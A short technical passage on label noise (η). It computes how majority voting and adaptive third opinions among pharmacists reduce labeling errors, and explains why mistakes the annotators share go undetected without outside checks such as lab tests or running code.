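Having several people label each answer reduces η if their mistakes are independent. Three pharmacists who are each wrong 10% of the time produce a wrong majority on 2.8% of answers. The hospital gets the same result by asking two and calling in a third only when they disagree, which takes an average of 2.18 labels per answer instead of three.

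Some errors, however, may be too hard for any of the pharmacists to recognise. If half of each pharmacist's mistakes are on answers that all three get wrong and the rest are independent, the majority is still wrong on about 5.8% of answers. Comparing the annotators' labels doesn't reveal these shared mistakes, because the labels match. The hospital can only find them with information that the annotators lacked, such as patient outcomes or laboratory tests. For code, running the program can provide it. Where no such check exists, η is unknown, and the guarantee covers only the errors that experts can recognise.
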